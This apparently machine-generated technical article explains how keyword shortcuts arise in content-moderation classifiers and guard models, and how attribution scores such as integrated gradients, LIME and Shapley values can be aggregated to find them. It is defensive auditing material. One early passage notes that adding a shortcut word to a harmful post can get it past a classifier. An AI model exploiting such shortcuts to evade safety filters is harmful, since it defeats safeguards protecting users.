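# Finding keyword shortcuts in content-moderation classifiers with class-specific attribution scores

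## Moderation classifiers and keyword shortcuts

Content moderation means deciding which texts an online service allows and which it removes, hides or sends to a human reviewer. Large services receive far more text than people can read, so they use moderation classifiers for the first pass and often for the whole decision. A moderation classifier is a model that assigns content to classes such as "allowed" or "harassment". Companies that run chatbots use the same kind of model, called a guard model, to screen users' prompts or the language model's responses. Developers train a network on labeled texts to reproduce the labels, rather than writing the rules by hand. The network can use anything in the texts that helps it predict the labels, including words that have nothing to do with harm.

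### From a text to a decision

The classifier gives a text a score for each class. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to 1 across the classes, which is how Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe the text classifiers they search for shortcuts in *UNMASK*. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks every text whose score for a forbidden class reaches it. A post that scores 0.62 for harassment is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 but allowed at 0.8. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) treats 0.5 as the default for guard models.

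A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts it passes. Raising the threshold for blocking text lowers the false-positive rate but tends to raise the false-negative rate, so the right setting depends on the use. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) give the example of a social media filter that needs a high threshold to avoid blocking innocent posts, while a tool meant to catch every instance of abuse needs a low one, even though this causes false alarms.

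Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier that scores harmless texts above harmful ones. If a harmless post about football scores 0.9 and a threatening post scores 0.4, every threshold gets at least one of them wrong. Keyword shortcuts cause this kind of error. A word tied to the harmful class gets harmless texts blocked, while a word tied to the allowed class lets harmful texts through, and someone who has found such a word can add it to a harmful post to get it past the classifier.

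### Which words count as shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. One example is a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the classifier predicted it fairly well while learning little about pneumonia itself. For moderation, it is more convenient to apply the term to the feature than to the rule. A shortcut is then a feature that a classifier relies on because it occurred with a label in the training data, even though it does not make the label correct.

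According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), a misleading correlation in the data becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. Ravuru and Srivastava give the example of the word "never" in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs whose labels include "contradiction". The odds of that label are 2.86 times as high when the word is present as when it is absent, but a model trained on MNLI may not use the word at all. Counting words in the training set therefore yields only candidates, and finding out which are shortcuts requires examining the model.

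Inspecting the model is also difficult because a word can push a score towards "harmful" for different reasons, some of them good.

- **The word is itself the violation.** "Stop editing this, you dumbass" is an example of explicit abuse from Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*. Under a policy that forbids insults, a filter that gives the insult a heavy weight is doing its job.
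- **The word is legitimate evidence, but not decisive.** Nejadgholi and colleagues study words of negative emotion. Calling a group of people disgusting is abusive, and telling somebody to stop calling them disgusting is not. Guard models meet the same problem with "kill", which *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) illustrates with a harmless prompt about terminating a computer process. A filter ought to take such words into account. It goes wrong when it treats them as sufficient.
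- **The word only went along with the label.** In a much-used Twitter dataset, Wiegand and colleagues found that "football", "commentator" and "announcer" occurred almost exclusively in abusive tweets. Many of the tweets in the sample were about women as football commentators, and many of those were sexist. Nothing about football makes a tweet abusive.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes these distinctions exact with two probabilities, which concern the correct label and not the model's output. The probability of necessity applies to texts that contain the word and carry the label. It is the chance that the correct label changes when the word is replaced with another that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that have neither, and is the chance that adding the word produces the label. When the label is abuse,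 both probabilities are close to zero for "football", while for "disgusting" necessity is often high and sufficiency low. An insult comes nearest to being high on both, but it isn't fully sufficient because a post may quote the insult to complain about it. If the classifier's abuse score drops when "football" is replaced with "cooking", the classifier has a fault, but a drop when "disgusting" is replaced with "friendly" may be correct.

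Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in tasks that require an understanding of language, no single word should carry information about the label, so even the link between "amazing" and a positive film review is spurious. They grant that the link is useful to anyone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. A moderation filter has a similar practical purpose and would work less well if it ignored insults, so their standard is too strict here. But if some single-word correlations are acceptable and others are not, statistics alone cannot separate them. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point about tasks in general, arguing that whether a feature is relevant depends on what the task is supposed to be. Somebody who knows the moderation policy therefore has to judge the words a filter relies on.

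### How data collection creates shortcuts

Harmful text is rare in most places. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain about 10 to 300 abusive ones. Developers therefore collect harmful text from places where they expect to find it and harmless text from elsewhere. The classifier in *SafeThinker* (2026) is a typical recent example. Its 6,000 harmless training texts come from Dolly and OpenAssistant, two general collections of instructions and conversations, and its 4,950 harmful texts come from a separate set of harmful queries.

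A made-up example shows how this affects a word unrelated to harm. Source A is mostly questions, and 5% of its prompts contain the word "write". Source B is mostly commands, and 40% of its prompts contain it. Within each source, the word is equally common in harmful and harmless prompts, so its presence is not evidence of harm. The table compares two ways of assembling 2,000 prompts from these sources.

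| Collection | Prompt contains "write" | Harmless | Harmful | Share harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All harmless prompts from A, all harmful prompts from B | yes | 50 | 400 | 89% |
| | no | 950 | 600 | 39% |
| Half of each label from each source | yes | 225 | 225 | 50% |
| | no | 775 | 775 | 50% |

When each label comes from its own source, the odds that a prompt is harmful are almost 13 times as high if it contains "write". The association disappears when both sources supply both labels, because the word indicates a prompt's source, and only in the first collection does the source determine the label. Fomin (2026) makes the general point in *When Benchmarks Lie* that if a dataset is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the class. Of the 17 datasets he used to evaluate detectors of malicious prompts, 11 contained only one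 class. The contrast between questions and commands is also realistic. Tasawong and colleagues observe that in the synthetic training data of WildGuard, a widely used guard model, harmless prompts are typically questions and harmful ones tend to be commands.

A word can also become falsely associated with harm when all the text comes from a single balanced source, if the collector is selective. Gardner and colleagues model this case. Suppose a word is equally common in harmful and harmless text, and the collector discards each harmless text containing it with probability r. For every harmful text with the word that enters the dataset, only 1 − r harmless ones do on average, so harmful texts make up 1/(2 − r) of the texts with the word. This share is one half when r = 0, two thirds when r = 0.5, and one when r = 1. It does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more text in the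 same way makes the false association easier to detect statistically but does not remove it.

Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations introduced by sampling from those that already exist in the world. Even perfect sampling would not remove the second kind. For example, the name of a group that abusers often target will appear disproportionately often in abusive posts, although the name itself does not make a post abusive.

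### Concentrated and spread shortcuts

"Football" and "write" are concentrated shortcuts, in which one word or very few words carry the whole cue. In a spread shortcut, many words or features each have a small influence. The Twitter dataset with the football commentators also contains a spread shortcut. Wiegand and colleagues report that a single account wrote 99% of its racist tweets, and that two accounts wrote more than 70% of its sexist ones. A classifier can learn those three writers' favourite topics and turns of phrase without any one word standing out. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction for detectors of malicious prompts, between trigger words and what they call instructional patterns, such as the one shared by "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread".

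Spread shortcuts are harder to find because each word in them is only weak evidence. Suppose a word occurs in 6% of the harmful training texts and 4% of the harmless ones. Seeing it multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5, as hundreds of ordinary words will. But ten such words in one text, if they occur independently of each other, multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the two classes are equally common, the probability of harm is then 98%, even though nobody would pick any of these words from a list. The question form that marks harmless prompts in WildGuard's data falls somewhere between the two kinds of shortcut, since it shows up in a handful of words ("what", "how", "can") and in the question mark.

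Deployed filters vary widely in how strongly they depend on such cues. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that several current guard models block harmless prompts more often as the number of trigger words rises, while the rate for others barely changes.

### Why a good test score does not reveal the shortcut

Developers normally set aside part of a collection before training and measure the classifier's accuracy on that held-out part. The held-out texts come from the same sources as the training texts, so they contain the same false associations. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing "write" and passes everything else is right on 1,350 of the 2,000 prompts in the table's first collection (67.5%), and it will do about as well on held-out prompts from the same two sources. On the second collection it is right half the time, no better than chance. A network that combines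 many such cues can get close to perfect on the held-out part. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that tests on data from the same distribution cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because both give the right answers there.

Fomin's results suggest how much testing on familiar datasets can inflate a detector's score. He tested classifiers that read the internal activations of a language model. Their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.997 on held-out texts from familiar datasets and 0.912 on datasets kept entirely out of training. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, since an unfamiliar dataset may contain harder cases. Using new sources for only one of the classes solves only part of the problem. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a test set whose harmful prompts come from three collections kept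 out of training, while its harmless prompts are all held-out examples from one familiar source. A classifier that had only learned to recognise that source would still classify the harmless prompts correctly.

Even a well-designed test with new sources says only that something fails to carry over. It does not name the word.

### From single explanations to a procedure

An attribution measures how much one word or feature moved the classifier's score for one text. A reviewer can go through the highest attributions for a decision and see whether they make sense. This is reasonable for a handful of disputed decisions, but it is a poor way to search for shortcuts. A reviewer who reads 200 randomly chosen explanations has an 18% chance of seeing a given word that occurs in one text in a thousand, and seeing it once doesn't establish a pattern. Shortcuts are also hard to notice when the decision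 is correct. If a filter blocks a sexist tweet about a football commentator and "football" has a high attribution, the explanation looks sensible because the tweet is about football. To recognize the shortcut, the reviewer would have to know that the word has the same effect in tweets about last night's match.

Finding a keyword shortcut requires examining many texts together. Image classifiers present a similar problem, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises most work on shortcuts in them for analysing images one at a time and lacking statistical tests for the whole dataset. Nejadgholi and colleagues distinguish explanations of individual decisions from explanations of a classifier's general behaviour, and note that aggregating the first kind can produce the second.

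To find keyword shortcuts, an auditor runs the classifier on a large set of texts and scores the words of each text by attribution. The auditor then combines the scores into one number per word, using class-specific weighting to raise words whose influence is concentrated in one class and lower those that matter equally in all of them. Because a shortcut spread across many words may leave no single word near the top, the auditor also groups related words or internal features and ranks the groups. The top candidates will include insults as well as words like "football", so the auditor next checks whether the classifier really depends on each candidate and whether the policy gives it any reason to. It makes sense to repair the classifier, for instance by changing the training data, only after these checks. Ravuru and Srivastava follow a similar sequence of discovery, verification and repair,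 but they start from patterns that a language model proposes after reading the training texts instead of from attributions.

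## From scores for one text to a ranking for the whole classifier

Before measuring how much "football" moved a filter's score, an auditor has to choose which output of the classifier to explain and what the text would have been without the word. Deleting the word and running the classifier again works badly when words act together. If a filter blocks a post only because it contains both "kill" and "them", deleting either word removes the whole score, so the effects of the two deletions add up to twice the original score. Common alternatives to deletion are integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values.

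### Integrated gradients

A neural classifier first converts each word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The gradient of the score with respect to these numbers measures how fast the score changes when they change slightly. Gradients take little compute but can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. Similarly, a classifier whose score is already close to 1 can be on a flat stretch, where even the decisive word has a gradient near zero.

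Their remedy is to start from a neutral baseline x′, move in a straight line to the actual text x, and add up the gradients along the way. If F is the score being explained, the attribution of the i-th input number is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the baseline scores 0.05 for "blocked" and the post scores 0.85, the attributions sum to 0.80. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. Training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for the absence of information, even though it doesn't correspond to any real text.

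In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over small steps. Between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough to get within 5% of the exact value, which the auditor can check by comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′). In one of the paper's own applications, a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for had learned a keyword shortcut, in which the name "charles" pushed the score towards "yes/no question".

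Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only their method satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they supply four sets of requirements that only this method satisfies within a class of methods. These results concern how a method divides up a score, and whether that division helps people find shortcuts has to be tested empirically.

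### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any classifier. The program makes many copies of a text, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from the words that remain. The weights w of this model minimise

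$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(F(z) - \sum_j w_j z_j\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here z is a masked copy, and z_j is 1 if the copy still contains word j and 0 if it doesn't. D is the distance between the copy and the original text. Copies closer to the original get more weight, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. w_j is the attribution of word j. A word that occurs three times in the text gets a single attribution, because LIME treats the text as a bag of words and removes all three occurrences together.

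Each explanation requires one run of the classifier per copy. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a decision by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, while a decision by a large image network took around ten minutes. To keep explanations readable, they allow only K words to have a nonzero weight, with K = 10 in most of their experiments. A search that aggregates explanations over many texts can therefore miss a shortcut word that has a small influence in every text, because the word may never appear in an explanation.

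LIME works well for common keywords even when applied to one text at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. One LIME explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, accuracy was only 57.3%. Finding a shortcut this common hardly requires a systematic search, since ten randomly chosen posts have a 92% chance of including at least one with the word.

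### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. For a text, the words are the participants and the classifier's score is what they produce. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the word joins a set of other words from the text. In the notation of Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, slightly simplified, the value of word i in a text of L words is

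$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{L-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big)$$

where S runs over all sets of the other words, including the empty set.

Suppose an imaginary filter has a shortcut for "football". The table shows its probability of "blocked" for every combination of the three words in the post "Awful football tonight", arranged to show what "football" adds.

| Other words present | Without "football" | With "football" | Difference | Weight |
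| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1/3 |
| "awful" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1/6 |
| "tonight" | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1/6 |
| "awful", "tonight" | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 1/3 |

The weighted average of the differences is 0.42, which is the Shapley value of "football". The same calculation gives 0.35 for "awful" and −0.03 for "tonight". The three values sum to 0.74, the difference between the score of the full post (0.84) and the score with every word masked (0.10). Simple deletion would give 0.54 for "football" and 0.50 for "awful", which add up to 1.04, more than the total difference of 0.74.

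According to *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy a standard list of fairness properties, and LIME may give inconsistent explanations because it violates those properties.

The drawback is cost. A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so programs estimate the values from a sample. One approach draws random orders of the words, adds the words one at a time, and averages the changes in the score. Another is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived from LIME. They showed that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values if a copy with |z| remaining words has the weight

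$$\pi(z) = \frac{L-1}{\binom{L}{|z|}\,|z|\,(L-|z|)}$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the program treats these two as constraints, so the fitted model must match the classifier exactly on both. In a ten-word text, a copy with one or nine words left gets 70 times the weight of a copy with five, whereas LIME's own weights favour only nearly complete copies.

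Yang and colleagues measured how closely repeated estimates agree. They explained the predictions of a BERT classifier (a widely used type of language network) on 500 restaurant reviews, using five random seeds for each review, and compared the resulting word rankings by rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means two runs put the words in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Estimator | Rank correlation between runs | Words shared by two top-five lists | Seconds per text |
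| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP, 25 copies | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 copies | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 copies | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 copies | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |
| 25 random word orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 |

With 200 copies, a common setting in the literature, two runs on the same review agree on about one of their top five words. Agreement is lower for longer texts. At the speeds in the table, scoring 10,000 texts would take nearly four days on a single high-end graphics processor with 2,000 copies each, and three weeks with 25 random orders. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the scores directly, in under 50 milliseconds per text. Training it requires reliable scores for about 5,000 texts, which take over ten days to compute at 184 seconds each, so it is worthwhile only for a large audit or one that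 the operator repeats. Such a network may also learn the typical influence of common words and miss the rare exceptions an auditor is looking for.

Integrated gradients is the practical choice for most searches with access to the network's weights, because it involves no random sampling and needs far fewer evaluations than LIME or Shapley estimates. An auditor who can only send texts to a filter and read the scores has to use one of those two methods instead.

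The methods can disagree even when they are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the entire output to the input of 1, because that input determines the minimum, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

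All of these methods also run the classifier on inputs it never saw in training. Yang and colleagues replace masked words with a padding symbol, which produces fragments such as the single word "football". By default, KernelSHAP fills in missing features from fixed reference data as though features were independent, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that KernelSHAP's results inherit this assumption. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that unnatural combinations of features distort Shapley values, but the path their own method follows from an all-zero embedding also passes through points that match no text.

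### Word pieces, signs and class scores

An attribution program's raw output has to be combined into one score per word. Many current classifiers split uncommon words into pieces, so "commentator" may get one number for "comment" and another for "ator". Integrated gradients returns a number for every dimension of every embedding. Adding up a word's numbers, with their signs, gives its score and leaves the total for the text unchanged. Averaging the pieces instead lowers the scores of long words for no good reason. For example, two pieces with 0.30 and 0.06 add up to 0.36 but average 0.18.

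In *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020) add the scores of overlapping phrases for the same reason. If "called the customer" scores 0.5 and "customer service" scores 1.2, they merge the two into "called the customer service" with a score of 1.7. In their experiments, this worked better than keeping the larger score. With Shapley values or LIME, an auditor can also mask all the pieces of a word at once. This leaves fewer units to sample, but the resulting Shapley value generally differs a little from the sum over the pieces.

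If the auditor explains the score for "blocked", a positive attribution means that the word pushed towards blocking the text, and a negative one means that it pushed towards allowing it. Many summaries take absolute values first, because otherwise a word with +0.2 in half its texts and −0.2 in the other half would average zero and look irrelevant. But absolute values mix words that get harmless posts blocked with words that let harmful posts through. They also make random error look like importance. If a word has no influence but each estimate is off by 0.05 in one direction or the other, its signed average over many texts will be close to zero, while its average absolute value will be 0.05. This is a reason to keep the signs at least until averaging has reduced the noise, especially with the less stable Shapley estimates.

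The choice of class score is easier to get wrong. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each class and turns these scores into probabilities. In a two-class filter, only the difference between the raw scores for "blocked" and "allowed" affects the decision. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both linear, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Reversing the difference therefore flips the sign of every attribution. If "football" gets 0.4 when the auditor explains "blocked" minus "allowed", it gets −0.4 for "allowed" minus "blocked". Attributions for the two probabilities also have opposite signs and equal sizes, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The auditor therefore needs only one set of explanations for a two-class filter.

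This symmetry disappears when an auditor explains each class's raw score separately. A word that adds 1.0 to the "blocked" score and 0.7 to the "allowed" score will seem important to both classes, although it changes the difference between the two scores by only 0.3.

A related trap is that programs commonly explain whichever class the classifier predicted, so a word that always pushes towards blocking gets a positive score in blocked posts and a negative score in allowed ones. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) point out in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* that in a two-class task a negative attribution supports the other class, so the auditor can convert all scores to one direction before combining the texts. This doesn't work with more than two classes, because an explanation of a post's high "harassment" score doesn't show how its words affected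 its "spam" score. The auditor then has to explain every class for every text. Integrated gradients needs a new set of gradients for each class, but LIME and Shapley estimates can reuse the same runs of the classifier, because each run returns all the class scores.

When attribution scores explain a probability, a word's score also depends on how probable "blocked" was without it. A word that triples the odds of "blocked" raises the probability by 0.25 in a post that starts at 0.5, but by only 0.02 in a post that starts at 0.97. If the scores instead explain the difference between the classes' raw scores, the word contributes the same amount in both posts.

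### Combining scores from many texts

Once every word in every text has a score, the auditor has to combine each word's scores into one number. Here a_ij is the attribution of word j in text i, N is the number of texts, and n_j is the number of texts that contain word j. The simplest rules for combining scores do not use a text's class.

- The sum adds up |a_ij| over all texts.
- The mean absolute value divides this sum by N. It is the standard summary in the SHAP software package. Since N is the same for every word, it ranks words in the same order as the sum.
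- The mean over containing texts divides the sum by n_j instead.
- LIME's global importance is the square root of the sum. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to choose a varied set of texts for a person to inspect, and there the root makes a difference because they add up the importance of several words. For ranking single words it makes none, as taking the root of every number leaves their order unchanged.
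- Rank-based scores count how often a word is among the most influential in its text and disregard the size of the attribution.

*NormLime* (2019) uses a variant of the mean in which a word's relative importance within each explanation determines how much that explanation counts.

For tables of patients or loan applicants, dividing by N and dividing by n_j usually give the same result, because every record has an age and an income. But most words occur in very few texts, and a handful occur in nearly all of them. The next table shows the effect for four words in an imaginary set of 10,000 posts. The last column is a rank-based score explained below.

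| Word | Texts containing it | Mean where present | Sum | Square root of sum | Rank score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the" | 6,000 | 0.01 | 60.0 | 7.7 | 0.30 |
| "idiot" | 150 | 0.35 | 52.5 | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| "football" | 120 | 0.30 | 36.0 | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| "cribbage" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Ranking words by the sum of their scores puts "the" first, although it hardly affects any decision. Ranking by the mean over the texts that contain each word puts "cribbage" first, although it appears in only one post, where its score may be due more to the surrounding words or to estimation error than to the word itself. Neither ranking puts "football", the word the auditor is looking for, at the top. In a real collection, the top of the sum ranking fills up with function words and punctuation, and the top of the mean ranking with names and misspellings that occur once or twice.

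van der Linden and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They trained a network to classify 3,000 sentences as positive or negative and another to assign about 20,000 newsgroup posts to 20 topics, explained the decisions on held-out texts with LIME, and ranked the words by several rules. They then removed words from each text in the order of the global ranking, up to 20 per sentence and 50 per post, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A good ranking should make it fall quickly. LIME's global importance did only slightly better than removing words at random, and the first few removals had no more effect than random ones. The mean over containing texts did clearly better on both tasks. So did a class-specific rule, homogeneity weighting, which came out ahead of the mean on the newsgroup posts.

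This is good evidence against ranking words by their summed scores, but weaker evidence that the mean is a good tool for finding shortcuts, because the test rewards a ranking for locating any influential words, legitimate or not. The test also relies on texts with words removed, and Sundararajan and colleagues caution that a score may drop after such a removal simply because the altered input is unlike anything the network was trained on. Very rare words do little harm to a ranking's result in this test, since each affects so few texts, but they would clutter a list that a person has to read.

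Zhao and colleagues moved to ranks because a phrase with one very high attribution could end up above phrases that matter regularly. Within each text they rank the phrases by attribution and keep only the top k. A phrase that made the top k in m texts, at ranks r, gets the score

$$\frac{1}{m+k}\sum \frac{k+1-r}{k}$$

A phrase earns 1 point each time it ranks first and steadily fewer points for lower ranks. Adding k to the denominator keeps phrases with few appearances from scoring too high. With k = 5, a phrase ranked first three times and second twice scores 0.46. A variant that awards 1/r points for rank r gives it 0.40.

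The rank scores in the table use k = 3. They assume that "idiot" ranks first in 120 posts and second in 20, "football" ranks first in 60, second in 40 and third in 10, "cribbage" ranks first in its only post, and "the" ranks third in 30 short posts. The order is now sensible, but "the" still scores higher than "cribbage" because the formula counts only the texts in which a word makes the top k, so the 5,970 posts in which "the" did nothing don't affect its score. If "the" had ranked first in the 30 short posts, it would have scored 0.91 and overtaken "football".

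An auditor can penalize rare words without this flaw by dividing the sum of absolute attributions by n_j + 10 rather than n_j. The scores are then 0.33 for "idiot", 0.28 for "football", 0.05 for "cribbage" and 0.01 for "the". The number 10 is arbitrary, so the auditor should try other values. Leaving out words that occur in fewer than, say, 20 texts is simpler, but it also discards any shortcuts among them.

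On reviews of electronic products, the ranking by Zhao and colleagues puts "easy" and "very pleased with" at the top for positive reviews and "poor" and "waste" at the top for negative ones. "No problems" ranks high on the positive list and "the problem" ranks high on the negative one, so a ranking of single words would have obscured an important distinction. The lists are plausible, but they are little evidence of whether the method would find a word that shouldn't influence the classifier.

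### What one summary leaves out

For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who regularly used explanation tools. All ten relied on the ranking by mean absolute value at some point in their work, although some knew that it underrates features that are rare but influential when present. The paper compares this ranking with others computed from the same SHAP attributions. One model used census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. "Capital loss" ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attribution, because a few people had extreme values. "Capital gain" ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the three most influential features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute value, 0.43, but was in the top three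 for 34%.

Seven of the developers then examined a model twice, first with the usual ranking and then with three more, based on the range, a "typical range" and how often a feature ranked in the top three. The extra rankings made them less sure that they understood the model, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. Five of the seven saw disagreement between rankings as a reason to investigate. One of them noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible and suggested an error in the data. The main complaint was the time it took to compare the rankings. The study was small, everyone saw the standard ranking first, and both datasets had few features compared with the vocabulary of a moderation filter. Still, its basic advice to check features that rank high on one list and low on another also applies to words in text.

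The summary statistics need adjusting when the features are words. Okeson and colleagues define the typical range as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a feature's attributions. If the auditor counts texts without the word, a word that pushes only towards blocking and occurs in fewer than 5% of texts has an attribution of zero at both percentiles. Its typical range is therefore zero, however strong the shortcut. This would happen to both "football" and "idiot" in the table above. A word's frequency in the top three is also limited by how often the word occurs, so "football" can't exceed 1.2% when it occurs in 120 of 10,000 posts. Both statistics are useful if the auditor computes them only over the texts that contain the word.

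Hinns and Martens (2025) faced the same problem with images in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. They divide each image into named parts, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark", and record the average attribution within each part in Segment Attribution Tables. They then combine the tables by averaging either over the images that contain a part or over all images, with zero entered where the part is missing. They note that averaging over all images can obscure rare cases, so they also report the average over images that contain the part and the number of those images.

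In their main experiment, they added a watermark to a varying share of the zebra pictures used to train a classifier to tell horses from zebras. Once about 15% of the zebra pictures had the watermark, it stood out in the tables as a strong influence. Accuracy on test images barely depended on the watermark until the share passed 25%, so the attributions revealed the shortcut before it did measurable harm. At the highest share, the classifier labelled every image with a watermark a zebra and every other image a horse.

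However, Hinns and Martens computed these tables on test images that all carried the watermark, and they had listed "watermark" among the parts to look for. An auditor of an unfamiliar filter can't count on either. In one of their tables, the watermark has an average attribution of 0.0135 and the mane 0.0051. If only 15% of the test images had carried the watermark, with the same attribution in each, its average over all images would have been 0.0020. Assuming every image showed a mane, the watermark would have ranked below it, and would have had to appear in about 38% of images to rank above it. Text makes part of the job easier because each word is its own label, so nobody has to list "football" in advance.

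Averaging over the texts that contain a word can still mislead, because it assumes that the word has much the same effect wherever it occurs. Van der Linden and colleagues single out this assumption as doubtful. The average of 0.30 for "football" could come from 120 posts with an attribution of 0.30 each, or from 60 blocked posts with 0.55 each and 60 allowed posts with 0.05 each. A word like "not", which can matter in either direction in any kind of post, might also average 0.30. Telling these patterns apart requires taking each post's class into account, which the sum, the two means, LIME's global importance and the rank-based scores all fail to do.

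## Weighting the ranking towards words that mark one class

Class-specific weighting compares a word's influence across the classes. If "football" has an attribution of 0.55 in 60 blocked posts and 0.05 in 60 allowed ones, the weighting should move it up the ranking. It should move down a word with an attribution of 0.30 in all 120 posts, as well as words such as "the", which matter slightly in every kind of post.

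### Homogeneity weighting

Van der Linden and colleagues' homogeneity weighting multiplies LIME's global importance (the square root of a word's summed absolute attributions) by a weight between 0 and 1. Computing the weight takes four steps.

1. For each class, add up the word's absolute attributions over the texts that the classifier put in that class, and take the square root.
2. Divide each class's root by the total of the roots. This gives the share of the word's importance that belongs to each class.
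3. Compute the entropy of the shares. It is 0 if one class has everything, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, if all shares are equal.
4. Rescale the entropy so that the lowest value among all words becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and subtract the result from 1.

In symbols, with a_ij for the attribution of word j in text i and S_c for the texts that the classifier put in class c,

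$$p_{cj} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_c} |a_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_{c'}} |a_{ij}|}}, \qquad H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj} \log p_{cj}$$

$$I_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) \sqrt{\sum_i |a_{ij}|}$$

The next table applies the rule to an imaginary filter with three classes and three words. The class columns contain summed absolute attributions.

| Word | Violence | Self-harm | Allowed | Global importance | Entropy | Weight | Final score |
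| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the" | 16 | 16 | 16 | 6.93 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| "kill" | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4.47 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 1.88 |
| "hotline" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

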